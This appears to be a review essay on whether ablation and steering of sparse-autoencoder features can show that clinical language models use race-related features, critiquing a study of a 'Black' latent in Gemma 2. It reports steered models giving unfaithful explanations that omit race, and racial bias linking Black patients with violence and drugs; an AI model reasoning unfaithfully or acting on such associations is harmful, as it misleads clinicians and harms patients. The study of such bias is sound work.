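# Correlation and causation in linking a model's internal features to clinical associations: what ablation and steering can establish

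## What does it mean for a model to use a feature?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside a neural network. Researchers look for internal quantities that track something a person can name, such as a drug, a symptom or a patient's sex, and then try to establish what the network does with them. This could be useful in medicine because a language model can estimate risk from a discharge summary, but its written explanation may omit what the estimate depended on. The model's internals might show whether the estimate depended on a laboratory value or on the patient's race.

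To say that a model uses a feature is to make a claim about cause and effect inside the model. Researchers often make this claim after finding a feature that is active whenever a clinical concept appears in the text. They conclude that the model uses the feature when it links the concept to a diagnosis, a risk or a patient group, a learned link called a clinical association. Observing that the feature and the concept occur together does not establish this, however many notes are examined.

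### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The numbers the model computes at a given layer and token, for a given input, are its activations. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the layers pass information through a running vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how each layer reads from the stream through a linear projection, computes something, and adds the result back in. At any point, the stream is only the sum of the original token's vector and everything the earlier layers have added. An experimenter can therefore add or subtract something at any chosen layer and let the remaining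 layers run on the altered vector. Any such deliberate change is a perturbation.

A feature is, as a working assumption, a direction in the model's activations that researchers take to stand for some property. The activations form a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and the further that point lies in the feature's direction, the more strongly the property is present. Researchers use directions instead of single neurons because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, review the usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network can have more features than its activations have dimensions, as long as each feature is rarely active. They also report that the strong claim that every concept is a direction has turned out false for some models,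 and that nobody has a satisfying formal definition of a feature.

The most popular tool for finding candidate directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few active units from a large dictionary. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released more than 400 of them for Gemma 2, a family of Google language models. An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into a list f of unit activations, and the decoder turns f back into an approximation x̂ of the original:

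f = σ(W_enc·x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec·f + b_dec

The W's are learned matrices and the b's are learned constant offsets. The list f is much longer than x. In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026), the SAEs for the small model GPT-2 have about 32,000 units for a residual stream of 768 numbers. The function σ sets most of f to zero. In Gemma Scope, it zeroes every value below a threshold learned separately for each unit. Training minimizes the sum of the squared difference between x and x̂ and a penalty on the number of nonzero units.

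Each unit i of the dictionary is a latent. It has an activation f_i and a direction d_i, which is column i of W_dec, so x is roughly a constant plus f_1·d_1 + f_2·d_2 and so on, with nearly all terms zero. Lieberum and colleagues use "latent" for what the SAE has learned and "feature" for what the language model itself supposedly contains. This distinction is useful because the training objective includes no measure of meaning. A latent gets its label after training, when a person or another model reads the texts on which it is most active and writes a description.

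*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) distinguishes the encoder's directions, which detect a feature, from the decoder's, which represent it in the reconstruction. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) examined SAEs on a toy model with known features, so every latent could be checked against them. Even when every recovered direction matched a true feature, the paper treats the match as a correlational result, because a latent's decoder direction can match a feature while the encoder never activates the latent when that feature is present.

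### Ablation, patching and steering

Researchers perturb a feature in three main ways. In the formulas below, x is the original activation and x′ is the modified activation that the remaining layers receive.

Ablation removes the feature's contribution:

x′ = x − f_i·d_i

This sets the latent to zero. One can also set it to its average over a dataset, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning for an activation. The formula subtracts from the original residual stream, as *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* does, so it leaves whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct unchanged. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, instead describe zeroing the latent and passing the decoder's output x̂ onward in place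 of x. That changes both the latent and the reconstruction error, and the error is not small. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which inserting a 16-million-latent dictionary into GPT-4 raised its prediction loss to the level of a model with a tenth of the training compute.

Patching replaces an activation with the one that the model computed on a different, matched input. For a single latent, with g_i as its activation on the other input:

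x′ = x + (g_i − f_i)·d_i

The other input determines which parts of the model a patching experiment can locate. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, patching from "The Louvre is in" into "The Colosseum is in" locates the parts that deal with the landmark, because the prompts are otherwise identical. Patching from the Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would instead locate the parts that track the language. A clinical equivalent is a pair of notes that differ only in the patient's stated race.

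Steering adds the feature's direction, at a strength α that the experimenter picks:

x′ = x + α·d_i

The formula allows α to fall outside the range of values that the model produces by itself.

For any perturbation, the experimenter must choose how to measure its effect. A common choice is the logit difference, which is the model's score for one answer minus its score for another, before the scores are converted to probabilities.

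### Seeing a value and setting it

Nicotine stains on a patient's fingers predict lung cancer, but scrubbing them off doesn't reduce the risk. In causal inference, p(y | h) is the probability of an outcome y among cases where h is observed to have a certain value, while p(y | do(h := v)) is the probability of y when someone sets h to v and leaves the rest of the system to run. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to language models, with h as an internal activation. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on activations to predict a property of the input, provides observational evidence, as does a list of the texts on which a latent is most active. Ablation, patching and steering are interventions because they set the activation.

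Nearly every discussion of these experiments also uses the terms "necessary" and "sufficient". A feature is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears without it, and sufficient if the feature alone produces the behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, pairs necessity with ablation and sufficiency with patching. This pairing is convenient but loose. In a patching experiment, the rest of the model keeps running on an input that lacks the information of interest, so a success means that the feature was enough given everything else the model was doing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states more carefully that ablation suggests necessity on a distribution of inputs and steering suggests sufficiency in a context.

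Neither necessity nor sufficiency implies the other, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with two toy circuits. In the first, a component C switches on only when A and B are both on. Breaking A breaks the output, so A is necessary, but restoring A alone when both are broken doesn't repair the output, so A is not sufficient. In the second, C needs only one of the two. Restoring A then repairs the output, but breaking A alone changes nothing because B still switches C on. A researcher who ablated A in the second circuit and saw no change might wrongly conclude that A plays no part.

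Joshi and colleagues set a stricter standard for necessity than most. They treat it as a counterfactual claim about what a particular input would have produced without the feature, and argue that an average effect over many prompts does not establish it. An experimenter can easily measure the effect on a single note by running the network on it twice, with and without the feature, which no clinician can do with a patient. It is harder to specify what stays fixed in the second run, which Joshi and colleagues insist on.

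In an ablation experiment, the choice of outcome measure matters as much as the choice of feature to remove. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) tested necessity by ablating SAE features from inputs that expressed a relation between words, and sufficiency by injecting the same features into neutral inputs. Both tests measured the logit difference of a probe. A positive result therefore shows that the edit changed what a classifier can recover, but does not establish that it changed what the model writes.

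### Five claims

With these terms in hand, one can take apart the sentence "the model uses this feature". Writers on the subject run together at least five different claims:

- The feature correlates with the concept: it is active more often, or more strongly, on inputs where the concept is present.
- The concept can be read from the activations: a probe trained on them predicts it better than chance.
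- Changing the feature can change the output, for some size of change.
- The feature carries the association on ordinary inputs: when a note mentions the concept, some of the effect on the output passes through this feature (how much is the mediated share).
- The association holds among patients.

Only the fourth counts as "use". The correlation and the readable concept both describe what an observer can detect in the activations. The correlation concerns one direction, while a probe may combine hundreds of directions to recover a concept that no single latent tracks well. Neither shows what later layers do. Sharkey and colleagues point out that researchers can train a successful probe on activations that have no causal connection to the output.

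Being able to read a state from a model's activations also doesn't guarantee being able to control it. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) studied models that agree with a user either to comply or because the user is factually right. The two kinds of agreement occupied distinct subspaces of the activations, which made it possible to tell them apart, but a steering vector computed from both together affected both alike. The paper limits its conclusion to edits of the residual stream, and finer-grained edits may work better.

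The inference people most often make without noticing is that a model uses a vector because the vector can control its behavior. Joshi and colleagues say that steering identifies a "control handle". If steering with a vector reliably makes a model more polite, that shows the vector can control politeness, but not that the model normally uses it to be polite. The vector may mix several concepts, other vectors may work equally well, and it may act through a route that the model's own computation never takes.

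Showing that a model uses a feature does not establish that the corresponding association holds among patients. A model can use a feature to carry an association that exists only in how people write about patients, and it can fail to use one that epidemiologists have documented for decades. The race-related latent that Ahsan and Wallace found in Gemma 2 is active on gestational hypertension, which is more common among Black patients, and also on cocaine use and incarceration. Its activation value does not distinguish a medical fact from a stigma.

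Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as making a stronger causal claim than the method supported. The count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which they mapped onto levels of causal claim, and they grant that some of this wording is disciplinary habit. Similar wording appears in the medical literature. Metzger, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, explain that one labels a latent by examining the clinical text that activates it most, and then describe the result as a concept "used by the model when generating outputs". The labelling procedure supports only a claim of correlation. They do add that SAE features generate hypotheses and cannot establish that a recommendation is correct or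 safe. That caution covers inferences from the model to the patient, but not the inference that the model uses a concept because a latent correlates with it.

### A constructed example

The following example, including its numbers, is invented so that readers can inspect every quantity. Its theme comes from the race study, but it is not evidence about any real model.

Take 1,000 clinical notes and a model with two features, each of which is either off (0) or on (1) in any given note. Feature r is active on signs that the patient is Black, and feature c on mentions of cocaine. The model's output is a logit difference, its score for "this patient is at risk of becoming violent" minus its score for "not at risk":

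logit = −1 + 2c + 3·max(0, r − 2)

The last term is zero as long as r stays at or below 2, and rises steeply after that. The notes fall out like this:

| | c on | c off |
|---|---|---|
| r on | 300 notes, logit 1 | 100 notes, logit −1 |
| r off | 100 notes, logit 1 | 500 notes, logit −1 |

Each feature is on in 400 of the 1,000 notes. An observer would see them on together in 300 notes, compared with the 160 expected if they were independent. Their correlation is (300·500 − 100·100) / (400·600), or about 0.58. Someone who guessed "cocaine" whenever r was on and "no cocaine" otherwise would be right in 800 notes, against 600 for someone who always guessed "no cocaine". The average logit is also higher when r is on (0.5) than when it is off (about −0.67), a gap of about 1.17. A report that the race feature is associated with a higher predicted risk of violence would therefore be accurate.

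Ablating r sets it to 0 in every note, but none of the thousand outputs changes, because the last term was already zero. Patching r between any two notes has no effect either, because it only swaps zeros and ones. Ablating c, by contrast, lowers the logit by 2 in each of the 400 notes where c was on. Every output is then −1, so the gap of 1.17 disappears.

Finally, steering r to 4 makes the last term 3·(4 − 2) = 6, which raises every logit by 6. For a note that mentions neither race nor cocaine, the logit goes from −1 to 5, and the probability rises from 27% to more than 99%. Steering r only to 2 would have shown no effect, and steering it to 3 would have shown a rise of 3.

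r predicts the output, removing r does nothing, and amplifying r has a huge effect. These results are consistent because they describe different parts of the system. The output differs between notes with r on and notes with r off because r tends to occur with c, which does affect the output. Three quarters of the notes with r on also have c on, compared with one sixth of the rest. Ablation compares r = 1 with r = 0, and the output doesn't change with r over that range. Steering sets r to values from 2 to 4, where the output changes steeply with r, but no note has ever produced values that high. Activations unlike any that the model produces on ordinary inputs are called off-distribution.

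Three of the five claims hold for r. It correlates with cocaine, lets an observer infer cocaine from the activations with fair accuracy, and can change the output. But it does not carry the association on ordinary notes. The table can't settle the claim about patients, since r and c might coincide because of who uses cocaine, or because of whom clinicians ask about it and what they then write down.

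This could not have been inferred from the gap alone. A different model, with the output −1 + 1.17r, would show the same gap on the same notes, but ablating r in that model would remove the whole gap. An analyst could have distinguished the two models without any perturbation by comparing notes with the same value of c. In the original model, the logit is 1 for all 400 notes with c on, whether r is on or off. But the analyst would need to suspect c already and have measured it. The feature that determines the output may have a misleading label in a dictionary of 16,000 latents, or may be missing from it.

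Theory and practice both suggest that a real network could contain something like the steep term. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists, among the assumptions a patching study must make, that the patch does not activate "dormant parallel circuits". Steering r violates this assumption. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) cites earlier work in which patching flipped a model's behaviour through a direction that the undisturbed model did not use. The same paper constructs matched pairs of inputs on which patching any single component changes the behaviour, but removing any single component does not. How often a clinical model behaves like the invented one is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between features.

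## What did one study of patient race find at each step?

Ahsan and Wallace ran a real version of the invented example in a study published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. They looked for a race feature in the 2-billion-parameter and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. Steering with the feature greatly changed one judgment about patients. Ablating it greatly changed the patients that the models invented, but barely changed the models' answers about real patient notes.

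### Finding the latent

Ahsan and Wallace used discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a database of deidentified records from a Boston hospital. They selected adults who had reported their race as white or Black and ran one summary per patient through the model. At every token, an SAE from Gemma Scope turned the middle layer's activations (layer 12 in the smaller model, layer 20 in the larger) into about 16,000 latent activations. Ahsan and Wallace kept each latent's highest activation in the note, which gave them one row of numbers per patient. They then trained a logistic regression probe to predict race from these rows, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero so that only the more predictive latents keep a weight.

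In both models, the latent with the largest weight had a description about African-American ethnicity, and the paper calls it the Black latent. Used alone, it predicts race with an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger. The AUROC is the chance that the latent has a higher value on a randomly chosen Black patient's note than on a randomly chosen white patient's note, so guessing gives 0.5. The paper describes the correlation as strong, which somewhat overstates the smaller model's result.

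Ahsan and Wallace point out that only 4.3% of the notes mention race, so the probe's task is harder than searching for the word "Black". They are right about the task, but this doesn't establish what the latent detects. Suppose the latent were active only on explicit mentions of race, and every mention were in a Black patient's note. If a fraction p of Black patients' notes had a mention, the AUROC would be 0.5 + p/2. With equal numbers of Black and white patients, p could be at most 8.6%, and the AUROC at most 0.54. If one patient in six were Black, p could reach 26%, and the AUROC 0.63. The paper doesn't report the proportion of Black patients, so explicit mentions might account for much of the smaller model's AUROC.

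The excerpts that activate the latent most strongly show that it also responds to other things. To interpret such excerpts, Ahsan and Wallace first had to replace many of the public descriptions of latents, which were based on general text. For example, a latent labeled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" was active on heart valve replacements, and one with a label about highway development was active on "bypass" in the surgical sense. They had a larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, write each new description from ten clinical excerpts that strongly activated the latent and ten that did not.

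The Black latent was active on "African-American" and "black female", as one would hope. It was also active on preterm labor and gestational hypertension in the smaller model and on uterine fibroids in the larger one, all of which are more common among Black patients. But it was also active on gunshot wounds and an altercation with the police in both models, and on cocaine use and incarceration in the smaller one. In one excerpt the incarcerated person is the patient's son, so the latent doesn't simply record a fact about the patient. Ahsan and Wallace found a latent with a similar pattern in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, but they report no steering or ablation there.

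This step supports the claim that the latent correlates with race, and shows that an observer can partly recover race from the activations. It also gives reason to suspect that the model links Black patients with violence and drugs. A list of the strongest activations cannot show how often the latent is active on text about cocaine in general, and it includes nothing about the model's answers.

### Steering the model toward "Black"

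Ahsan and Wallace tested for an effect on the output using brief hospital courses, which summarize what happened to a patient during a stay. They asked the model, "Based on the note, is the patient at risk of getting belligerent?" The model had to state the patient's race first, then answer "Yes" or "No", then give its reasoning.

They raised the Black latent with a formula from Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. If r is the Black latent and f_max is the highest activation of any latent on that input, the steered value is

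f_r′ = f_r + α·f_max

All other latents keep their values, and the remaining layers receive the decoder's output:

x′ = W_dec·f′ + b_dec = x̂ + α·f_max·d_r

This differs from the simplest form of steering in two ways. The size of the push depends on the input, through f_max. The push is also applied to the SAE's reconstruction x̂ instead of the original activation x, so steering also discards whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct.

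On 500 notes, the share of "Yes" answers rose by 0.51 in the smaller model and by 0.80 in the larger. The outputs described the patient as Black in all cases for the smaller model and in 78% for the larger. For comparison, Ahsan and Wallace steered with latents for white patients. Those outputs described the patient as white in 80% of cases for the smaller model and 100% for the larger, but the share of "Yes" answers changed by only −0.01 and 0.09, respectively.

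Ahsan and Wallace found no mention of race in the steered models' written reasoning, which they searched for words such as "African", "Black" and "racial". In the paper's example, the smaller model originally answers that the note does not mention race and that the patient is not at risk. After steering, it labels the patient African American, answers "Yes", and cites the patient's stress, anxiety and psychiatric medication. They conclude that the explanations are unfaithful, meaning that they omit something that caused the answer. The prompt asks for the reasoning after the answer, so the result may not carry over to a model that reasons at length before it answers.

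These results show that raising the latent can change what the model writes about a patient. The paper makes the stronger claim that such latents "mediate a causal effect on outputs". Several features of the design make it hard to know how much of the effect is due to the race latent, or whether anything similar happens when the model processes an ordinary note.

The first of these is how Ahsan and Wallace chose the steering strength. They tried values of α between 0.01 and 5 on 100 separate notes and picked the one with the highest ratio of "Yes" rate to perplexity. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts a text, and it rises when steering garbles the output, so this rule favors strengths that produce many "Yes" answers in fluent text. Arad and colleagues also divided by perplexity, but their numerator counted how often words related to the latent's concept appeared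 in the text. An equivalent rule here would have picked the strength at which the model most reliably described the patient as Black, without considering the "Yes" rate. Ahsan and Wallace evaluated on new notes, so the rise in "Yes" answers is not a statistical fluke of the selection, but it is closer to the largest effect that fluent steering can produce than to a typical one.

The selected values of α were 0.03 for the smaller model and 0.06 for the larger, near the bottom of the range. Because α multiplies the strongest latent's activation, whose size the paper doesn't report, these low values don't establish that the steering was gentle. The paper also doesn't compare the steered value with the latent's values on notes describing Black patients, so a reader cannot tell whether steering recreated an ordinary state of the model or an off-distribution one. Even an ordinary value would give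 limited assurance that steering worked through the model's usual pathway. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that patching along a direction, with a value taken from a real input, can change the output through a normally dormant pathway. They consider the residual stream, where Ahsan and Wallace intervened, less prone to this.

The prompt also makes the result harder to interpret, because it asks for the patient's race before the "Yes" or "No" judgment. A language model produces one token at a time, and each token depends on the text so far, including what the model has just written. Once steering has made the model write "Race: African American", those words can influence its answer. The latent may have changed the judgment directly, or it may only have changed the written race, which then changed the judgment. Either would be disturbing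 in a clinical tool, but only a direct effect would show that the latent itself links race to belligerence. The paper doesn't report either of the two runs that could separate these possibilities: steering without asking for the race, and supplying "Race: African American" as text without steering.

In the larger model, a rise of 0.80 means that at least 80% of the notes went from "No" to "Yes", but only 78% of the outputs named the patient as Black. The answer therefore changed without the written label in at least 2% of the notes, and possibly in as many as 22%. Even at 22%, either explanation could account for most of the effect.

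The white latents rule out the simple explanation that writing down any race makes the model more likely to answer "Yes", but they are otherwise an imperfect match for the Black latents. Ahsan and Wallace could not find a suitable white latent in the middle layers, where the candidates were also active on phrases such as "white blood cell". They instead used layer 19 in the smaller model and layer 31 in the larger, about three quarters of the way through each. Arad and colleagues, who studied the same models, found that latents this late tend to promote particular output words much more than latents in the middle layers do. A late latent might therefore make the model write "white" but leave few layers in which to affect a judgment. The larger model's white latent also needed a strength (α) of 0.9, fifteen times the value for its Black latent.

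The paper and its appendices report no control experiment that steers with randomly chosen latents and searches for a strength in the same way. They also report no control question. A latent that pushed the model toward "Yes" on every question would give the same result on the question about belligerence.

Ahsan and Wallace did not add "African-American" to the notes and ask the model about belligerence again. That comparison may be the most informative, and it needs no access to the model's internals. Without it, the size of the association on ordinary inputs is unknown, as is the share that might pass through the latent.

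### Removing the latent from invented patients

To test ablation, Ahsan and Wallace first asked each model to write a fictional vignette, a one-line description of a patient with a given condition, including the patient's race. They sampled 500 vignettes per condition and counted how many described a Black patient. They then set the Black latent to zero and sampled again. For comparison, they left the model intact and added an instruction to avoid demographics that merely reflect stereotypes.

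| Condition and model | Share Black, original | With ablation | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse, smaller model | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| Gestational hypertension, smaller model | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| Uterine fibroids, larger model | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.84 |

Averaged over the three conditions, the instruction lowered the share by 18 percentage points and ablation lowered it by 34. The ablation result is the study's best evidence that a model uses the latent, because removing the latent noticeably changed the model's ordinary vignettes, and the test did not depend on pushing the latent to an unusually high value.

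However, Ahsan and Wallace chose these conditions because the latent was strongly active on them, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere. They also passed the SAE's reconstruction onward, so the drop partly reflects whatever the SAE missed. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, a page in a public catalogue of SAEs, lists figures for what appears to be the SAE in the smaller model. The reconstruction captures 75% of the variance in the activations and raises the model's prediction loss from 2.94 to 3.05. Such a small increase makes general damage an unlikely explanation for a fall from 0.88 to 0.46. But those figures come from general text and the base model, while Ahsan and Wallace applied the SAE to the version of Gemma trained to follow instructions. Running the model on the reconstruction with nothing ablated would have shown how much of the drop came from the reconstruction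 alone.

The paper also treats a lower share of Black patients as better and sets no target. Gestational hypertension is more common among Black patients, so a model that never described a Black patient would get the best possible score and still be wrong. The experiment does establish that the latent affects how often the model writes "Black". Deciding whether 0.52 is fairer than 0.85 would require facts about patients that the experiment does not include.

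An earlier study from the same group, *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues), found something similar for gender. In three open models, gender information was concentrated in the MLP layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. Patching those activations reliably changed the patients in generated vignettes. Demographic information thus seems fairly easy to locate when the task is to write a patient's demographics.

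### Removing race latents from decisions about notes

The next tasks were closer to clinical use. Ahsan and Wallace made two versions of each hospital course, identical except that one described the patient as African-American and the other as white. They asked whether the patient was at risk of cocaine abuse (437 notes), gestational hypertension (229) or uterine fibroids (223). They removed notes that made the answer obvious, such as those containing the phrase "cocaine abuse". A fourth task used 100 pairs from Q-Pain, a set of short cases in which the patient should receive pain medication. These pairs also varied the patient's first name to suggest a race.

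For each version, they computed the logit difference between "Yes" and "No". The racial gap is the Black version's difference minus the white version's. Because the two hospital courses differ only in the stated race, the gap is a causal effect of those words on the model's output, regardless of any claim about features.

All five gaps were statistically significant but fairly small, ranging in size from 0.15 to 0.51. Considering only "Yes" and "No", a shift of 0.51 changes the probability of "Yes" by at most 13 percentage points, and by that much only when the model is close to undecided. The gaps also varied in direction. In the pain cases, the larger model was less likely to offer medication to Black patients, while the smaller model was more likely to.

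Ahsan and Wallace then widened their search for the latents responsible from the Black latent to every latent whose clinical description concerned race or ethnicity, and removed false positives by hand. This left seven latents in the smaller model and nine in the larger. Ablating any one of them had an estimated effect of at most about 0.07. For gestational hypertension and fibroids, the Black latent had the largest effect of these latents.

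To measure the effect of ablating all the race latents together, they used the fractional logit difference decrease (FLDD), for which they cite Makelov and colleagues:

FLDD = 1 − (logit difference after ablation) / (logit difference before ablation)

The results ran from 0.01% to 2.9%. Ablating race latents in five consecutive layers gave almost the same numbers, with a maximum of 3.0%. FLDD measures how strongly the model leans toward "Yes" or "No" overall, while racial bias is a difference between two such leanings. The low values are therefore not decisive evidence that the latents do nothing.

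Suppose a model gives a logit difference of 5.0 for the Black version of a note and 4.5 for the white version, a gap of 0.5. An ablation that lowered the first to 4.5 and left the second unchanged would remove the bias completely. Its FLDD would be 10% on the Black version and 0% on the white version, or 5% on average. Another ablation might lower both by 2.5, to 2.5 and 2.0. Its FLDD would be 50% and 56%, but the gap would still be 0.5. FLDD can therefore be low when an ablation removes all of the bias and high when it removes none. The ratio also becomes unstable when the original logit difference is near zero. The estimates for single latents have the same basic problem because they also measure a change in overall leaning.

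Fortunately, Ahsan and Wallace also measured the gap itself again after ablation:

| Task | Model | Racial gap before | Change after ablation | FLDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 0.15 | none | 0.8% |
| Gestational hypertension | 2B | 0.18 | falls by 0.03 | 1.1% |
| Pain medication | 2B | 0.17 | none | 0.01% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 0.51 | falls by 0.05 | 2.9% |
| Pain medication | 9B | −0.20 | none | 0.3% |

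Calculated from the paper's rounded figures, ablation removed about 10% of the gap for fibroids and about 17% for gestational hypertension. Rounding alone could put the second figure anywhere from 14% to 20%, and the paper gives no margin of error for either reduction. These percentages are more direct evidence than FLDD of whether the model uses the race latents. A small part of the effect of stated race appears to pass through those latents in two tasks, but the study detected none passing through them in three others.

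Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race worked better, significantly reducing the gap in four of the five tasks. For cocaine abuse it overcorrected, and the model became more inclined to answer "Yes" for white patients. Prompting therefore beat ablation on the notes, the reverse of the vignette result. Prompting also does well on AxBench, a general benchmark for making a model write about a chosen concept. Arad and colleagues list a score of 1.075 for prompting Gemma-2-9B and 0.191 for ordinary SAE steering at layer 20. Selecting latents by their effect on the output raised the SAE score to 0.546, about half the prompting score.

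A successful instruction can make an answer less biased, but it doesn't show where the bias is. Because of the overcorrection, users would also have to check the instruction's effect separately for every task.

### Why the vignettes and the notes might differ

Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race may be comparatively localized in simple tasks, where a single latent matters, and more dispersed and entangled with clinical concepts in complex ones. They conclude that if race is mixed into clinical concepts, removing it may also remove medically relevant information. They add that the interpretability tool has not served its purpose if someone must check whether each active clinical concept actually represents race.

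Their explanation is plausible, but they hedge it with "perhaps", and the experiments do not test it. Besides differing in complexity, the vignette task gives the model a condition and has it produce a race, while the note task gives it a race and has it answer a question about a condition. A latent that helps the model write "Black" could matter a great deal for the first task and very little for the second, even if both were equally simple. Testing a short prompt that states a race and asks about a condition would help separate the effect of complexity from the effect of which attribute the model is given.

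The missing effect may also have gone through parts of the model that the ablation did not touch. The study selected race latents by their descriptions, so it would have missed a latent that carries the effect of race but has a clinical label. It would also have missed anything outside the SAE's dictionary, and any copy of the race information held outside the ablated latents. Since the paired notes differ only in the stated race, one could investigate this by comparing all 16,000 latents between the two versions and patching the ones that change, whatever their labels.

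Steering the Black latent had a large effect and ablating it had a small one, but these results do not quite show that it is like feature r in the invented model, which is powerful when amplified and idle otherwise. Ahsan and Wallace steered the latent on the question about belligerence and ablated it on questions about diagnoses and pain medication. They did not ablate it on the belligerence question, where it might carry a real association, or steer it on the diagnostic questions, where it might have little effect at any strength. The vignettes also show that the latent is not idle in general.

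It is also unclear how far these findings generalize because, as the paper notes, the steering and ablation results come from one model family, the clinical notes come from one hospital, and the comparison covers only Black and white patients.

### The university's account

Northeastern University's *New research decodes hidden bias in health care LLMs*, a news article about the study, presents the SAE as a possible way to warn physicians. Ahsan says in the article that the SAE will "light up" when it detects a latent related to race, showing her that race "is being factored in and it's informing the output".

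The first part of that describes what an SAE does, which is show that a latent is active. The second part is a claim about use, and the paper's own results on notes count against inferring use from activity. A race latent can be active on a mention of a relative in prison. When Ahsan and Wallace ablated the race latents on notes that stated the patient's race outright, the racial gap stayed the same in three of five tasks and shrank by less than a fifth in the other two. A physician who relied on latent activity could see a race latent become active when race had little influence on the answer. She could also switch off every latent with a race label and still get an answer that depended on race.

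The article describes the associations with incarceration, gunshot wounds and cocaine, and the hope that physicians could "intervene" on biased behavior. It omits the weak ablation results on patient notes, which the paper's abstract mentions. It acknowledges that asking a model for unbiased answers helps, but that some risk of bias remains. It does not report that, on the tasks closest to clinical work, this request reduced the racial gap more reliably than editing the latents did.

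## What does co-activation with a clinical concept show?

A physician who sees a latent activate on a note has to trust its label to learn anything from it. The label summarizes co-activation, meaning the latent is active more often or more strongly on text where some concept is present than on text where it is absent. Dictionaries contain thousands or millions of latents, so researchers usually have one language model write the labels and another check them.

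### How a latent gets its label

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source pipeline for this job. They run a model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of general text and record where each latent is active. For each latent, they give 40 passages of 32 tokens each to Llama 3.1 70B, with the active tokens marked and their activation values listed, and ask what the passages have in common. A scoring model then uses only this description to predict where the latent is active in other passages.

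That prediction can be set up in several ways. In detection, the scoring model reads whole passages and picks out the ones that activate the latent. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scoring model judges whether they are the ones that activate the latent. Fuzzing scores agreed best with human ratings of 81 descriptions (rank correlation 0.69, compared with 0.59 for detection).

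Current tests are typically small. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) scores each of 100 units on 20 passages, 10 where the unit is active and 10 where it is inactive, so random guessing would score about 0.5. Units averaged 0.866 in a model designed to be interpretable and 0.565 in a small conventional model.

### What a good score supports

A good score supports a prediction about when the latent will be active, but a researcher can infer the concept from an active latent much more reliably than an active latent from the concept. This is because half of the test passages activate the latent, while very little ordinary text does. Suppose a description fits 87% of the passages where a latent is active and 13% of those where it is silent, and the latent is active in one passage in a hundred. Out of 10,000 passages, the description fits 87 active ones and 1,287 silent ones, so when it fits, the latent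 is active only about 6% of the time.

A good score also doesn't show that the model has learned anything. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) and on copies with randomized weights. They labelled and scored 100 latents from each SAE. The fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions of the largest model overlapped. A model with random weights has learned no medicine, so a high score can't be evidence of a clinical association.

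The likely reason is that even a random network turns the same word into a consistent vector, which an SAE can pick out. When Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random vector every time it occurred, the scores fell to about chance. They also found that latents from the random networks tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens, while latents from the trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers. The scores don't reflect this difference, so it is useful to check whether a latent labelled "cocaine" also responds to "crack" or to a positive drug screen.

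All of these scores concern the text that activates a latent. They don't measure the latent's effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues devised a separate score for that.

### Strong activations and weak ones

People often write labels from the passages that activate a latent most, as Ahsan and Wallace did when they relabelled latents using clinical excerpts. Paulo and colleagues tested what this leaves out by scoring descriptions of more than 500 latents. For each latent, they used 100 passages that didn't activate it and 100 that did, with ten from each tenth of its activation range. Descriptions based on the strongest examples were concise and good at ruling out passages that didn't activate the latent, but they missed more of those that activated it weakly. Sampling examples from the whole range helped, though it sometimes produced descriptions too broad to mean much.

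Scoring a latent's description on strong examples hides how poorly it may fit weaker ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported significantly lower scores on randomly chosen fragments than on a mixture of random and top fragments. For a clinical latent, researchers can count how often the concept appears at each level of activation. If nine in ten of the strongest passages mention cocaine but only one in ten of the weakest do, then "cocaine" is a poor description of the latent's activity on most notes.

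### The word and what came before it

A latent that is active at the word "cocaine" may not represent cocaine. A transformer's attention mechanism moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector at "cocaine" can also contain the patient's race from the opening line, or the fact that the sentence began with "denies".

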